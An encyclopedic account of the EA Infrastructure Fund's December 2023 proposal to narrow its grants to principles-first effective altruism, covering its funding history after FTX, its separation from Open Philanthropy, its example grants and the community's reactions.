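# The EA Infrastructure Fund's plan of December 2023 to focus on principles-first effective altruism

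## The fund and its money before the plan, up to autumn 2023

The EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) makes grants to people and organisations that support the effective altruism community. On 6 December 2023 its managers proposed to stop funding groups and other community building devoted to a single cause, such as AI safety, and to focus on what they called principles-first effective altruism. They meant building a community around impartial altruism that weighs problems by their size, without assuming which problem matters most.

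Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find out what helps others most, and then try to do it. They disagree about the answer: some give to global health charities, some work on farm animal welfare, and some try to prevent catastrophes from engineered pandemics or advanced AI. Many in the last group are longtermists, who think the effects of present choices on the far future carry great moral weight. Besides this direct work, members do "meta" work, which helps other people do good. It includes student groups, career advice, fundraising, and cause prioritisation, which is research that compares problems with one another. Some meta work serves the whole movement, and some, which EA members call cause-specific field-building, recruits and supports people for one problem only.

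EA Funds, the organisation behind EAIF, started in 2017 inside the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's conferences and online forum. It left CEA in 2020, but both remained part of the same charity, the Effective Ventures Foundation. Donors choose among four funds. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) covers AI safety and other catastrophic risks, the Animal Welfare Fund covers animals, the Global Health and Development Fund makes grants recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell, and EAIF covers meta work. In 2022, EAIF paid out $13 million, the LTFF $12 million, the Animal Welfare Fund $6.4 million and the Global Health and Development Fund $4.8 million, according to *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023). Linch and calebp are the forum names of Linch Zhang, who handled communications for EA Funds, and Caleb Parikh,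 who ran it and was its only full-time employee. Most of the fund managers worked part-time and had day jobs in the fields they funded.

EAIF had previously been called the EA Community Fund and the EA Meta Fund, and its managers interpreted its remit broadly. EA Funds' description of its purpose was also broad: to improve projects that use EA principles "by increasing their access to talent, capital, and knowledge". In *EA Infrastructure Fund's Plan to Focus on Principles-First EA*, Zhang, Parikh and Barnes (2023) counted 499 grants worth about $18.9 million since the start of 2020, an average of roughly $38,000. Recipients included local EA groups, podcasts, rationality meetups, AI safety retreats, fundraisers for global health charities, and some young global health projects that did not clearly fit another fund. One grant of $8,300 paid for a short Czech book and brochure introducing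 EA, and another of $43,308 supported two organisers of the Spanish-speaking community for a year. A $50,000 grant bought computing infrastructure for AI safety researchers, though it is hard to see why this came from EAIF rather than the LTFF.

Most of the fund's spending was recent. The EA Infrastructure Fund (2024) reported 347 grants totalling $13.4 million for 2022 and the first half of 2023, about 70% of both the number and the value of its grants since 2020. That total is hard to reconcile with a payout of $13 million in 2022 alone, unless one figure counts payments and the other counts new awards. One donor supplied most of the fund's income during those 18 months.

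### FTX and the higher bar

That donor was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. It was the largest funder of EA community building. The FTX Foundation, funded by the people behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was briefly a rival, having quickly become a major funder of longtermist and EA organisations. In November 2022 FTX collapsed amid evidence of fraud, and the foundation's grantees lost its funding.

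While the collapse was still unfolding, Open Philanthropy announced a pause on most new longtermist commitments, including those in AI risk, biosecurity and EAIF's own field, the growth of the EA community. Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but more projects would now compete for its grants. A fall in Meta's share price had also shrunk its capital, and the longtermist community was still growing. Open Philanthropy would therefore have to turn down some projects it would earlier have funded. It promised to honour existing commitments and keep making some urgent grants, and it expected no immediate change to its global health work.

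*We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky 2023) describes the standard that replaced the pause around the turn of the year. Holden Karnofsky and the team leads at Open Philanthropy ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, added some made by FTX-linked funders, and sorted the list into tiers. They then asked how far down the list they could fund each year without running out of longtermist capital in less than about 20 years, while leaving some room for growth. They decided to fund everything in the top four tiers, and the fifth under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate. By that standard, about 40% of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist grantmaking in the period, by dollars, would have qualified outright, and at most about 70%. Karnofsky gave 55% as a reasonable single estimate.

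Karnofsky called the exercise messy and pragmatic, and said the grants below the line had not been bad. Total longtermist spending was to stay flat or rise. But a project just under the new line needed another funder, and other funders had less to give, as EAIF's own donations show. Linch and calebp reported that Open Philanthropy provided 84% of the fund's money in 2022, and donations that year came to $10 million. If the percentage applies to that sum, everyone else gave about $1.6 million, or roughly $130,000 a month. By the summer of 2023 Parikh expected $67,000 a month. Parikh and Zhang blamed the decline on the FTX crash, the funding gaps it had opened at other organisations, and poor returns on tech stocks and cryptocurrency.

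### The separation from Open Philanthropy

In August 2023 EA Funds and Open Philanthropy announced that they would become more independent of each other. Max Daniel, EAIF's chair since mid-2021, had joined Open Philanthropy in November 2022, and Asya Bergal chaired the LTFF while working there. Claire Zabel, who supervised both of them at Open Philanthropy, sat on the board of Effective Ventures in the UK and met Parikh regularly to advise on EA Funds. Open Philanthropy also paid EA Funds' whole operating budget, about $700,000 a year. EA Funds said that Daniel would step down on 2 August and Bergal in October, and that Parikh would report to a board member from outside Open Philanthropy.

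Open Philanthropy's staff had proposed the first steps, and Parikh shared their reasons. After FTX collapsed, small projects depended heavily on one funder and had reason to fear disagreeing with it. Within EA Funds, several fund managers had wanted to give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than either Parikh or Open Philanthropy's own grantmaker thought necessary. Parikh did not promise a new philosophy of grantmaking, though. In the later appeal, the two fundraisers said they did not expect a substantial shift in worldview, but expected to make fewer of the same errors as Open Philanthropy.

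In place of a fixed grant, Open Philanthropy would give EAIF and the LTFF two dollars for every dollar from other donors, for six months and up to $3.5 million per fund. It would not match donations from very large funders, since their money might only create a new dependence. The funds also had to keep operating broadly as before. Zabel added that donors should not take the match as a strong endorsement, and that the money would otherwise probably have gone to other grants in Open Philanthropy's longtermist portfolio.

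Parikh thought EAIF could make $800,000 of worthwhile grants a month. Expected donations of $67,000 a month would grow to about $200,000 with the match, leaving the fund $600,000 a month short, or $3.6 million over the half-year. Since the match would add two dollars to every extra dollar donated, another $200,000 a month from the public would close the gap, but donors would have had to give four times as much as they were giving. The LTFF was short by a similar amount, $640,000 a month, but it started with nearly twice the donations.

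The $800,000 figure is best treated with some caution. Zhang and Parikh derived it from the share of EAIF's past spending that they believed would meet Open Philanthropy's bar for community building, but they had only brief input from Open Philanthropy and did not check the result there. The fund was therefore still using Open Philanthropy's standard to measure its needs while trying to become independent of it. By 13 September, EAIF had raised or been promised about $500,000, which the match increased to $1.5 million, enough for about $250,000 a month. The LTFF had raised more than twice as much from donors.

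In a comment on the appeal by Linch and calebp, MichaelStJules questioned the official account of the split, pointing out that Open Philanthropy had just raised its bar for longtermist work and suggesting that the match might be something like a parting grant to funds that no longer met it. The public record neither confirms nor rules out this explanation. Zabel's remark about endorsement is compatible with it, but Zabel also wrote that the funds had supported valuable projects Open Philanthropy had not come across itself.

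A longtime donor commented under EA Funds' August announcement that EAIF and the LTFF would struggle to attract individuals until they made as good a case as the animal and global health funds, and that they had looked like a slush fund for friends of Open Philanthropy. The donor later conceded that this impression might be out of date or unfair to the LTFF, but still said that EAIF's grants had often made them cringe, given what the animal or global health funds could have done with the money. Someone giving a few hundred dollars, unlike a large institution with staff to examine each grant, mostly has to rely on the fund's description, and EAIF's covered almost anything. Parikh and Zhang wrote in their appeal that they wanted a more coherent vision for EAIF and a clearer case to put to donors, though they expected much of this to depend on a new chair, whom they had yet to find.

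### Effective altruism or its causes

During the same months, senior figures in the movement were asking whether to recruit people to effective altruism or directly to AI safety, animal welfare or global health. FTX had damaged the movement's reputation, and the rapid progress of AI had brought in people who cared about AI risk but had no interest in the rest of effective altruism.

In March 2023 Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy convened a working group on the question. Its members were Zabel and James Snowden from Open Philanthropy, Max Dalton and Nicole Ross from CEA, Niel Bowerman from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Will MacAskill, and an Open Philanthropy employee who staffed the group. They circulated memos and gathered a little evidence on how FTX had affected EA's image. They stopped after two meetings, partly because they found it hard to identify disagreements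 that would change what anyone did. At the end they filled in an anonymous survey, with instructions not to think too hard about the answers.

Respondents rated how far the movement should shift its outreach from EA to the separate causes, on a scale where 5 meant no change and 10 meant causes only. All but one answered between 6 and 8, and the other answered 3. On average, they rated the damage to the EA brand at 4.5, where 5 meant moderate and 10 meant catastrophic. Nearly all wanted funders to keep paying EA group organisers, and none wanted to drop the term "effective altruism". They also agreed that CEA should try replacing one of its three annual conferences with one on existential or AI risk.

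The answer most relevant to EAIF concerned Open Philanthropy's own structure. It had a longtermist community-building team under Zabel and another under Snowden for global health and wellbeing, but none for EA itself. Five of the eight respondents favoured a separate programme for "EA qua EA", two opposed it and one was neutral. Support for a separate programme is consistent with the wish to shift outreach toward causes. Once AI safety has its own recruiters, whatever remains under the EA name can stop recruiting for it, but then needs a funder.

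Readers of the results objected to the membership of Berger's group. One noted that many members were current or former trustees or executives of Effective Ventures, which was then under scrutiny by the Charity Commission, the regulator in England and Wales, and that nobody represented animal welfare. Another pointed out that the group included nobody from a major organisation outside the longtermist camp, such as Charity Entrepreneurship, which starts new charities. An organiser from EA NYC, the New York group, argued that people who meet hundreds of newcomers see the value of general EA groups differently from people in head offices, and warned against dismantling groups that had taken years to build. Some were also uneasy that a funder had led the discussion, and some suspected that "cause-specific" in practice meant AI safety. These complaints are fair, because the group's members controlled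 or advised on much of the money, and several could make decisions in their own jobs even though the group did not claim to make any.

A broader survey followed in August, before the Meta Coordination Forum, an invitation-only meeting of people who lead meta work. Forty-one of the 45 invitees replied, mostly by rating statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Mean |
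|---|---|
| AI safety work should include many more people who are not into EA | 5.7 |
| Most EA outreach should include discussion of AI safety | 5.6 |
| Most AI safety outreach should leave out EA ideas and frameworks | 5.4 |
| The top 20 universities should have separate EA and AI safety groups | 5.4 |
| The movement should focus more on building particular fields than on building EA | 4.7 |
| Cause-specific conferences should replace all the general EA conferences | 3.1 |

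The respondents showed a much clearer preference for separating AI safety from EA than for shrinking EA. The separation would be mainly on AI safety's side, since they expected EA groups to keep talking about AI. On average, they thought 47% of the community's resources should go to reducing existential risk from AI. The survey gives the working group little independent support, because all eight people from that group were among the invitees. The organisers also warned that the answers were quick and did not represent the movement. In a separate anonymous questionnaire, 23 invitees rated how much their organisation deferred to Open Philanthropy in setting its priorities. The mean was 4.4 out of 7, compared with 2.1 for CEA.

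Open Philanthropy's own plans therefore matter more than either survey. Zabel's team expected to spend proportionally more on field-building for longtermist causes and less on EA field-building, and had begun this shift before the working group met. The team still planned to invest meaningfully in EA and had not decided how large the shift would be.

By the end of September, Open Philanthropy had renamed its Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism) team the Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building team (Open Philanthropy, 2023). It was advertising a post on the team for AI safety capacity-building alone, explaining that the team was handling a large and growing number of requests for such work. The team also wanted to try AI alignment groups at more universities, after promising early results from groups whose members did serious technical reading together.

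In October, Ajeya Cotra, who led Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety, was asked in a public question session why "longtermism" had been dropped from the team names (Cotra, Hazell and colleagues, 2023, *AMA*). She replied that nobody needs a longtermist philosophy to work on AI or biological risks, and that the change marked no sharp break with how the teams had been operating. She was probably right about the continuity, since the team had already been shifting its grants toward particular risks. For an organiser whose group promoted effective altruism in general, that shift mattered more than the new name.

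## What the December 2023 plan proposed and why

The plan began as an internal memo by Parikh, which Zhang adapted for the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The "I" in the published text is Parikh, but Zhang wrote many of the words. According to a footnote, Zhang liked the vision and had tried to convey it faithfully, but was uncertain how it compared with other plausible visions for the fund. Tom Barnes, a part-time fund manager at EAIF, was the third co-author. He was also excited about the change, but was unsure whether the project was viable, how the fund would evaluate grants under it, and whether the idea was philosophically coherent.

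They called the plan tentative and asked for comments, especially from donors and grantees. James Herbert replied that the lack of principles-first funding had been a key point in a draft strategy for 2024. Parikh warned against relying on the post, because EAIF was not fully committed to carrying out the plan as described, and would feel bad if anyone made large irreversible decisions because of it. Parikh said a more official announcement would almost certainly follow if the fund did commit.

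Zhang, writing as Linch, had mentioned a likely focus on "principles-first EA" two months earlier, in *What do Marginal Grants at EAIF Look Like?* (Linch, 2023). Another footnote in the December post defined the phrase and gave "EA qua EA" and "community-first EA" as alternative names. The approach would not presuppose particular empirical beliefs about, for example, when artificial general intelligence will arrive or whether shrimp are sentient. It would still assume some moral beliefs, as the fund's proposed mission shows. Parikh presented this as one interpretation of the phrase. CEA later restated its own position in *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA*, which reported no consensus among longer-serving staff about what the term meant.

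### A clearer goal for the fund

Parikh's first argument was about management. As head of EA Funds, Parikh could not say what EAIF was ultimately trying to achieve, which made it hard to assess the fund's performance. Fund managers had the same trouble with individual applications. To compare two projects, they might have to weigh a "neartermist" career, which helps people or animals alive now, against a longtermist one. Donors could not easily tell whether the fund served their aims, and this mattered more as EAIF turned from Open Philanthropy to individuals for funding, since individuals had less time to study its grants. Applicants were unsure what the fund was looking for. With a narrower remit, fund managers could specialise, and other funders could fund the areas EAIF had left.

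Nearly all of this reasoning would support any narrow focus. If EAIF had decided to pay only for fundraising for GiveWell's recommended charities, donors could have compared the money raised with the money spent, and no fund manager would have had to weigh one kind of career against another. Progress on principles-first EA is much harder to measure. The focus doesn't remove the need to compare careers either, because a general EA group may send one member into global health and another into AI safety, and a fund manager deciding whether the group is worth its grant still has to value both. Harri Besceli, who joined EAIF as a fund manager in 2024, was happy with the new focus but still said that one of the fund's main challenges was knowing what kind of grantmaking to concentrate on.

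Some of the trouble also came simply from a lack of proper evaluation, which would make it hard for a fund with any remit to judge its grants. In the EA Infrastructure Fund's public question session of January 2024, Barnes said that the fund had no process for reviewing how its past grants had turned out. Grantees filled in a short form after six months, and when one applied for a renewal, the fund managers could compare the results with the original plans. Barnes considered the lack of a proper evaluation function a problem.

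One part of the managerial case does support principles-first EA in particular. Parikh thought other EA funders were neglecting it, and that EAIF would complement their work by taking it on. Barnes later put this in terms of comparative advantage. Open Philanthropy had far more money and was paying directly for community building within particular causes, so Barnes guessed that the share of all funding going to principles-first work would fall even after EAIF's change. On this view, the plan was mainly about what one small fund should do rather than the whole movement, although Barnes thought, without much confidence, that a push in the same direction would also be healthy for the community. Comparative advantage seems a better reason for the choice than the need for a clear goal, but it depends on other funders covering whatever EAIF gives up.

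### The case for effective altruism itself

Parikh's second argument was that the movement was worth fighting for, because it had drawn many people to problems that Parikh considered pressing and had been "a beacon for thoughtful, sincere, and selfless individuals" who wanted to find one another. Parikh thought the movement had at some point begun to put recruitment ahead of this ethos and had moved away from what made it special. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had helped to clarify parts of this argument.

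Parikh offered no evidence of the drift beyond personal impression, and conceded that a more recruitment-minded movement might be better for the world. This is a large concession, because an impartial funder should prefer recruiting people straight into AI safety or animal welfare if that does more good, even if community spirit suffers. The first merit of EA on Parikh's list, that it had attracted capable people to important problems, is also a success of recruitment. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that a sincere and open-minded community will do more good in the long run than one designed to recruit efficiently. That may well be true, but Parikh did not argue for it at length.

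Parikh accepted that the FTX scandal had justifiably hurt the movement's reputation, but suspected that the damage was less severe than it looked. The working group of senior figures had judged the damage to be about moderate earlier that year. Parikh thought there were lessons to learn from FTX, but no reason to abandon the brand or stop building the movement.

Another worry was that organisations central to the movement might each turn to direct work. Each could have good reasons to do so, even though together they might want more resources to go to principles-first EA. This is a familiar problem with shared goods, and a dedicated fund is a sensible response. The problem also explains why Parikh thought that support at this moment could make the movement meaningfully more likely to thrive in the long term.

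The most specific complaint was that effective altruism had mostly stopped "noticing what is important to work on". In the past its members had discovered important ideas or adopted them early, but Parikh saw few recent attempts to bring such people together to look for new causes. Barnes agreed, and said in the January question session that much of the intellectual progress of the 2000s and early 2010s had come from several places, including GiveWell and the early Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Barnes had seen less of this kind of work on new ideas since.

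EAIF's own record fits the complaint. Angelina Li looked through the fund's grants database for that session and could not find a grant from the previous year that seemed likely to help the movement notice a new priority. Li then asked how many such projects EAIF expected to attract. Barnes roughly accepted the premise and explained why they were scarce. The search can lead somewhere counterintuitive or controversial, people need enough financial and intellectual security to spend time on causes that may come to nothing, and the results are useless unless others, including people with money, act on them. It can also take a very long time to learn whether the work mattered. EAIF would probably have to solicit such projects, for example by publishing requests for proposals. The old, broad EAIF had already been free to fund this research, which weakens the link between the complaint and the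 remedy. Turning away AI safety groups would leave more money and attention for such research, but people would still have to propose projects.

### The mission and its limits

Under the new mission, EAIF would build and empower a community of people trying to find the actions that do the most good "from a scope-sensitive and impartial welfarist view". Being scope-sensitive means caring how many are affected and by how much, so sparing a thousand people an illness matters far more than sparing ten. Being impartial means giving the same benefit equal weight whoever receives it. According to CEA's statement, in practice this often means attending to animals, future generations and people in low-income countries. Being welfarist means measuring good by how well lives go for those who live them, so a forest is worth protecting only for the sake of the creatures it affects.

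Welfarism rules out more than it may seem to. In a comment on the post, Emre Kaplan gave the example of laws against killing male chicks in the egg industry. Such laws are urgent to anyone who thinks killing is bad in itself, but a much lower priority to someone who counts only welfare, because the chicks live for three days at most. Parikh was not very worried about this and considered welfarism broad enough for the fund's purposes.

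Linch and calebp had already used all three terms in their August appeal to donors to describe the people EAIF meant to help. But the December plan changed the list of things the fund would turn down.

Parikh and Zhang proposed to support three kinds of work:

- Cause prioritisation, including the careers organisations 80,000 Hours and Probably Good, and retreats for researchers in young fields such as the ethics of digital minds, where the results could help the movement decide whether to invest more.
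- Growing the EA community, through local and university groups with high intellectual standards, or an op-ed on the world's most pressing problems.
- Infrastructure, especially tools for better reasoning, such as Guesstimate, a spreadsheet for uncertain quantities, and the prediction market Manifold. The LTFF had earlier given Manifold $200,000.

They also listed work that EAIF might have funded before but now would not: an introductory website on AI safety, travel money for students attending a conference on alternative proteins, a community group for AI safety or animal welfare, a university society for global health, and an organisation raising money for global health charities. They added that many such projects might still be excellent. They said people doing meta work on longtermism or catastrophic risks should apply to the LTFF, whose scope already included community building around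 those problems, and people doing meta work on animal welfare should apply to the Animal Welfare Fund. They named no fund for global health, which readers soon noticed.

A narrow subject could still qualify. In an appendix, Parikh listed projects that would be exciting to fund, including research on wild animal suffering, the possible suffering of current AI systems, and how to govern the world after artificial general intelligence. Each of these could be a cause of its own. They seem to qualify because few people were working on them, so a grant would help to find out whether they deserved more attention, whereas an AI safety group recruits for a field the movement has already chosen. However, the appendix also notes that Parikh, who was acting chair of EAIF, did not plan to stay in the post indefinitely and would probably not try to make such grants while in it.

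### Twelve invented grants

The post illustrated the rule by applying it to twelve fictional applications, all fundable under the old policy. Zhang had made them up for the October article by blending real grants and changing details. That article sorted fifteen such projects into tiers by how much money EAIF would need to raise over six months before it was likely to fund them, so projects in lower tiers had higher priority.

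| Invented grant | Cost | October tier | Under the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast on new thinking from a range of causes | $25,000 | $100,000 | In |
| Programme introducing college freshmen to EA | $35,000 | $1 million | In |
| National coordinator for EA Colombia | $12,000 | $1 million | In |
| Student magazine on issues like biosecurity and factory farming | $9,000 | $1 million | In |
| Two organisers for a skills programme in Indonesia's EA community | $35,000 | $5 million | In |
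| Repeat of a study on perceptions of the EA brand | $11,000 | $5 million | In |
| Cause prioritisation organisation with four staff | $500,000 | $10 million | In |
| EA group for professionals in a US tech hub | $45,000 | $1 million | Unclear |
| Housing for 15 student interns in EA hubs | $40,000 | $5 million | Unclear |
| Biology PhD student's month at a US think tank | $6,000 | $100,000 | Out |
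| Fundraising in Singapore for global health charities | $170,000 | $5 million | Out |
| Programmes to increase the impact of biomedical engineers and scientists | $75,000 | $5 million | Out |

The tiers show how far the new scope departed from the old priorities. The biology student was one of only two projects that EAIF might have funded with its first $100,000, but under the plan the student would have to apply elsewhere. Parikh said in the comments that the application clearly belonged with the LTFF. The cause prioritisation organisation fits the new mission better than anything else in the table, yet it had been in the last tier, which the fund was unlikely to reach. It ranked that low partly because of its cost. The ranking was also rough, as Linch Zhang had warned, because Zhang knew EAIF less well than the LTFF and found it harder to generalise from the reasoning behind EAIF's past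 grants.

The organiser of the tech hub group wants $45,000 to run it for nine months. Under the old policy, EAIF would only have had to decide whether the group was worth the money. Now a fund manager must also predict what its members will talk about. The LTFF should fund the group if it is mostly about AI safety, which is fairly likely in a tech hub, and EAIF should fund it if it discusses effective altruism more broadly. But the money goes out before the group has met, and a group that starts with a broad programme may drift toward AI because its members work on it. Parikh's answer was that EA Funds could move applications from one fund to another, so an applicant would lose little by choosing the wrong one. A group that divides its meetings between AI and other topics would still be hard to assign to either fund.

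The interns' housing is a stranger case, because housing is not itself tied to a cause. The post assigned it to the LTFF if the interns worked mostly on longtermist causes, which was plausible given who offers internships in those cities. Eligibility would then depend on other organisations' hiring, which the applicant does not control. The student magazine, which covered two causes, qualified easily. The post gave no reasons for its three exclusions. The Singapore project is plainly fundraising for one cause, but the biomedical programme is limited to a profession, and which single cause it serves is less obvious.

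### Measures, open questions and timetable

Parikh proposed six possible signs of success. Four were counts of people: those who explicitly use EA principles in large decisions, those who can explain the disagreements between longtermists and neartermists and between advocates for humans and advocates for animals, those in jobs that do substantial good by a range of credible moral views, and those who engage meaningfully with the community. The other two were the quality of discussion on the EA Forum and similar platforms, and the calibre of people attending EA Global, CEA's conference series.

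These were predictions of what would improve if the fund was doing well, and Parikh did not intend to optimise for them directly. One reason, which Zhang gave in the comments, was that judging a community too closely by short-term results, such as lives saved, money donated or people placed in impactful jobs, risks favouring one worldview and may be unhealthy for the community over time. "We want the community to be neither a factory nor a social club," Zhang wrote. Parikh similarly worried that if the fund published exact criteria, applicants might write their proposals to fit them. Parikh was also interested in weighting the counts by quality, perhaps through a fairly neutral rating of people's competence and dedication, but expected this to be controversial and hard to do without favouring one worldview.

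The caution is reasonable, but it weakens the managerial argument for the plan. A donor who wanted to know whether EAIF was succeeding would have to look at the state of the whole movement, which depends far more on CEA, Open Philanthropy and the news than on a fund whose average grant was about $38,000. The post set no baselines or targets and left the metrics for later.

The plan closed with five questions for readers: whether its vision was philosophically coherent, whether one narrow worldview would come to dominate the fund, whether effective altruism could still be a beacon after FTX, whether donors were excited, and whether others in the community thought this work was a priority compared with progress on the main causes themselves. The last question is the hardest for the plan, because a reader already confident that AI safety or animal welfare matters most has little reason to fund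 a community that treats that as an open question.

EAIF planned to collect comments and informal promises of money until the end of 2023. In the first quarter of 2024 it would refine the vision, define the metrics, hire a chair and more fund managers, and phase out the old version of the fund, partly through final "exit grants" to existing grantees. The new chair would start in the second quarter, during a three-month trial, and if that went well EAIF would continue under the new vision from July. The fund had very few people to do this work. By Barnes's account, it had five part-time fund managers in the summer of 2023, three after the separation from Open Philanthropy, and by late 2023 only Barnes, part-time, with Parikh as acting chair. Barnes doubted that their work on EAIF over about three months amounted to more than a quarter of one full-time job.

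## How donors, grantees and community members responded

Most people who commented on the plan in December 2023 approved of it. The post by Zhang and colleagues scored 224 in the EA Forum's voting, and most of the critics began by welcoming a narrower scope. The commenters were self-selected forum readers, though, and nobody in the thread wrote as the organiser of an AI safety group or global health society that would lose its funding.

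### The gap in global health

Jason, a forum user whose comment drew the most votes, thought the plan made sense but would leave a student society for global health with no fund to apply to within EA Funds. AI safety and animal welfare projects could turn to the LTFF and the Animal Welfare Fund, but the Global Health and Development Fund (GHDF) mostly made larger grants to established organisations, and its website said it did not accept applications. EA Funds' scope statement did allow GHDF to support fundraising for people in the poorest regions, and the fund had already made a grant to One for the World, which does this.

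Jason suggested that GHDF start taking the applications EAIF would no longer consider, or that EAIF keep funding global health for a fixed period, using only donations marked for that purpose. EAIF could also phase out this work more slowly, to give other funders time to step in. Exit grants would help existing grantees, but not people who had put months into a new project expecting to apply to EAIF. Jason thought leaving all this to Open Philanthropy would be a step backward, because EAIF was trying to depend on it less.

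Zhang agreed that this was the most important short-term problem with the new scope, and offered to raise the slower exit with the team, but had no say in EAIF's decisions. One of Zhang's two doubts about moving the work to GHDF was that many of its donors might feel betrayed if much of their money went to meta projects. Zhang guessed that they wanted perhaps 10–20% more risk than GiveWell's All Grants Fund, which supports a wide range of health programmes. But Isabel Arjmand of GiveWell, in a reply to Grilo (2023), *My quick thoughts on donating to EA Funds' Global Health and Development*, wrote that the two funds now filled a very similar niche and that a donation to either should have about the same impact. GHDF's donors were therefore not getting the extra risk that Zhang guessed they wanted.

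Zhang also doubted whether anyone good wanted to assess these projects. Parikh had the same worry, and told Grilo, who had taken up Jason's proposal, that accepting applications depended mostly on finding evaluators EA Funds could trust. Parikh had met few people who seemed likely to do an excellent job compared with GiveWell, and asked for names. Jason asked whether good meta projects were really so much harder to find and assess in global health than in longtermism or animal welfare, and whether a shortage of skilled evaluators might be the reason, but nobody answered. Zhang thought secure funding and more time spent on hiring might eventually solve the problem, and that some fund, possibly within EA Funds, should do this work in the long run. Zhang considered Open Philanthropy's global health team too inclined toward projects with quick, measurable results.

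Parikh's main objection was that meta work in global health might do less good than giving the money directly to GiveWell's charities. Such work could recruit people for existing organisations, but Parikh thought most of the jobs open to people in rich countries, especially junior ones, were unexciting. It could also produce new fundraising organisations, but Open Philanthropy already supported these, and EAIF would still support those that covered several causes. Finally, it could produce new charities, but to Parikh's knowledge few of these had outperformed GiveWell's best charities by GiveWell's own standards. In the same comment, Parikh invited anyone interested in field-building for people in the middle or later stages of a career, "in any cause area", to apply to EAIF, which is hard to reconcile with the scope the post had just set out.

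Jason replied that a new charity need not beat GiveWell's best if it brought in money that would otherwise have done little good. If a start-up grant leads to a charity that each year draws $1 million away from ineffective charities and spends it on work half as effective as GiveWell's, the result is worth as much as giving GiveWell's charities $500,000 a year. Jason argued that many donors would never give to GiveWell's charities anyway because, for example, they care only about mental health or find bed nets unappealing. Parikh did not accept this reasoning, noting that GiveWell's charities also raise a lot of money outside effective altruism, and that a charity better than 98% of others could still be far less effective than the very best.

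The gain depends on where the million dollars would otherwise have gone. If all of it would have gone to charities that achieve almost nothing, Jason's figure is right. If $200,000 would have gone to GiveWell's charities, the gain falls to $300,000, and if half would have, there is no gain. Neither of them estimated this share. In the later discussion Jason mentioned evangelical Christians in the United States who give only to organisations they consider sufficiently Christian, and a commenter called katriel said that Charity Science Health had decided in 2019 to stop seeking money from donors who would otherwise support GiveWell's top charities. These examples make it plausible that some new charities can raise money that would not otherwise go to GiveWell's charities, but they don't show how a grantmaker could recognise those charities in advance. Jason conceded that many such opportunities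 would be difficult to find and evaluate.

Grayden, who strongly favoured putting principles first, had a different reason to worry about losing global health. Grayden thought it was often a good introduction to the idea of effectiveness, and that people who grasped the idea may then be more open to animal welfare and catastrophic risks. RomanHauksson agreed that it was an excellent introduction but objected to using it as a pipeline to other causes because that felt deceitful. RomanHauksson also thought the movement would last longer if it was honest about what most of its members cared about. Parikh was sympathetic to Grayden's general point but had seen little evidence that global health worked better as a starting point. Parikh had come to effective altruism through global health, but perhaps only because most of the introductory material at the time was about it.

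Parikh then suggested that EAIF could judge projects by the principles they promoted, whatever cause they used as an example. It could fund "giving games" about global health if these taught people to care about impartiality and cost-effectiveness. This rule is sensible, but it is looser than the one in the post, which excluded any university society dedicated to global health, even though such a society could teach the same lessons.

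### Projects on the boundary

Rockwell, who had been unsure what EAIF covered when referring people to it, liked the plan but expected wide grey areas, including in fundraising. A group that raises money only for animal charities clearly has one cause, but one that raises money for both people and animals alive today has more than one and still leaves out the long-term future. Parikh replied that EAIF only wanted to avoid projects clearly focused on a single cause, and could consider ones that did not cover all of effective altruism. The group helping both people and animals would probably belong with EAIF.

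Rockwell also worried that applicants would present single-cause projects as principles-first, though there was already strong pressure to present general projects as work on existential risk. Parikh shared the worry. Both kinds of relabelling are easy when an organiser can truthfully describe the same reading group as being about AI or about how to do good.

Parikh had directed the biology student from the invented grants to the LTFF. Rockwell asked how sure the student would have to be of working on biological risks rather than global health, and whether someone split 75:25 between the two should apply to EAIF instead. Parikh said offhand that someone with that split probably should. EAIF would mostly be looking for people who used EA principles to choose a career, rather than people who already thought in terms of a cause.

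So the same month at the same think tank could fall inside or outside the fund's scope, depending on how the student had reasoned about it. Parikh refused to give firm criteria for fear that applicants would game them, which is understandable when the test concerns someone's state of mind. A student set on biosecurity who knew the cutoff could claim to be less certain. But applicants' confusion about what EAIF wanted was one of the reasons for the plan, and keeping the criteria secret would preserve some of that confusion.

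Larks found the tighter remit plausible but asked about projects that fit nowhere else, for which EAIF had been a funder of last resort. Larks wanted somewhere to send them where generalists with no commitment to a cause would assess them, even if few were likely to beat the best work on AI, global health or animals. Zhang suggested Manifund, a website where projects seek funding, but noted that it was more of a platform than a grantmaker. Parikh also suggested appealing to individual donors on the EA Forum, though neither option guarantees the assessment Larks wanted.

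### Moral uncertainty

The example of the male chicks came from emre kaplan, who asked how EA Funds dealt with moral uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which moral theory is right. Kaplan thought a purely welfarist fund was not necessarily a mistake, since it might make up for most people giving welfare too little weight. Kaplan also asked whether EA Funds would prefer newcomers to choose their projects on entirely welfarist grounds, having faced a similar problem when drafting a mission for another organisation.

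Parikh thought moral uncertainty mattered mainly when one view might determine every decision, or when the method of analysis unfairly favoured one view. Parikh thought the best response was to choose a general decision-making policy that would have good results overall, while paying attention to common-sense morality and to rules against certain acts. Parikh found this position hard to explain and admitted that such difficulty usually meant not understanding something well. Parikh also left open what EA Funds wanted from newcomers.

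MichaelStJules pointed out that some welfarist views can treat chick culling as very bad. Critical-level utilitarianism, for example, counts a new life as an improvement only if its welfare exceeds some threshold, and a three-day life may well fall short. But the objection is then to creating such short lives, and killing still has no special moral importance.

### AI safety "eating" effective altruism

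A commenter called freedomandutility hoped the plan would protect the movement from AI safety "eating" EA, a danger Will MacAskill had described in reply to *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (Banerjee, 2023). Dave Banerjee, who had just resigned as president of Columbia University's EA group, argued that introductory courses and retreats were steering students toward longtermism and AI safety before they could properly weigh the arguments. MacAskill agreed that local groups had a problem, since new AI safety researchers are easier to count than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions.

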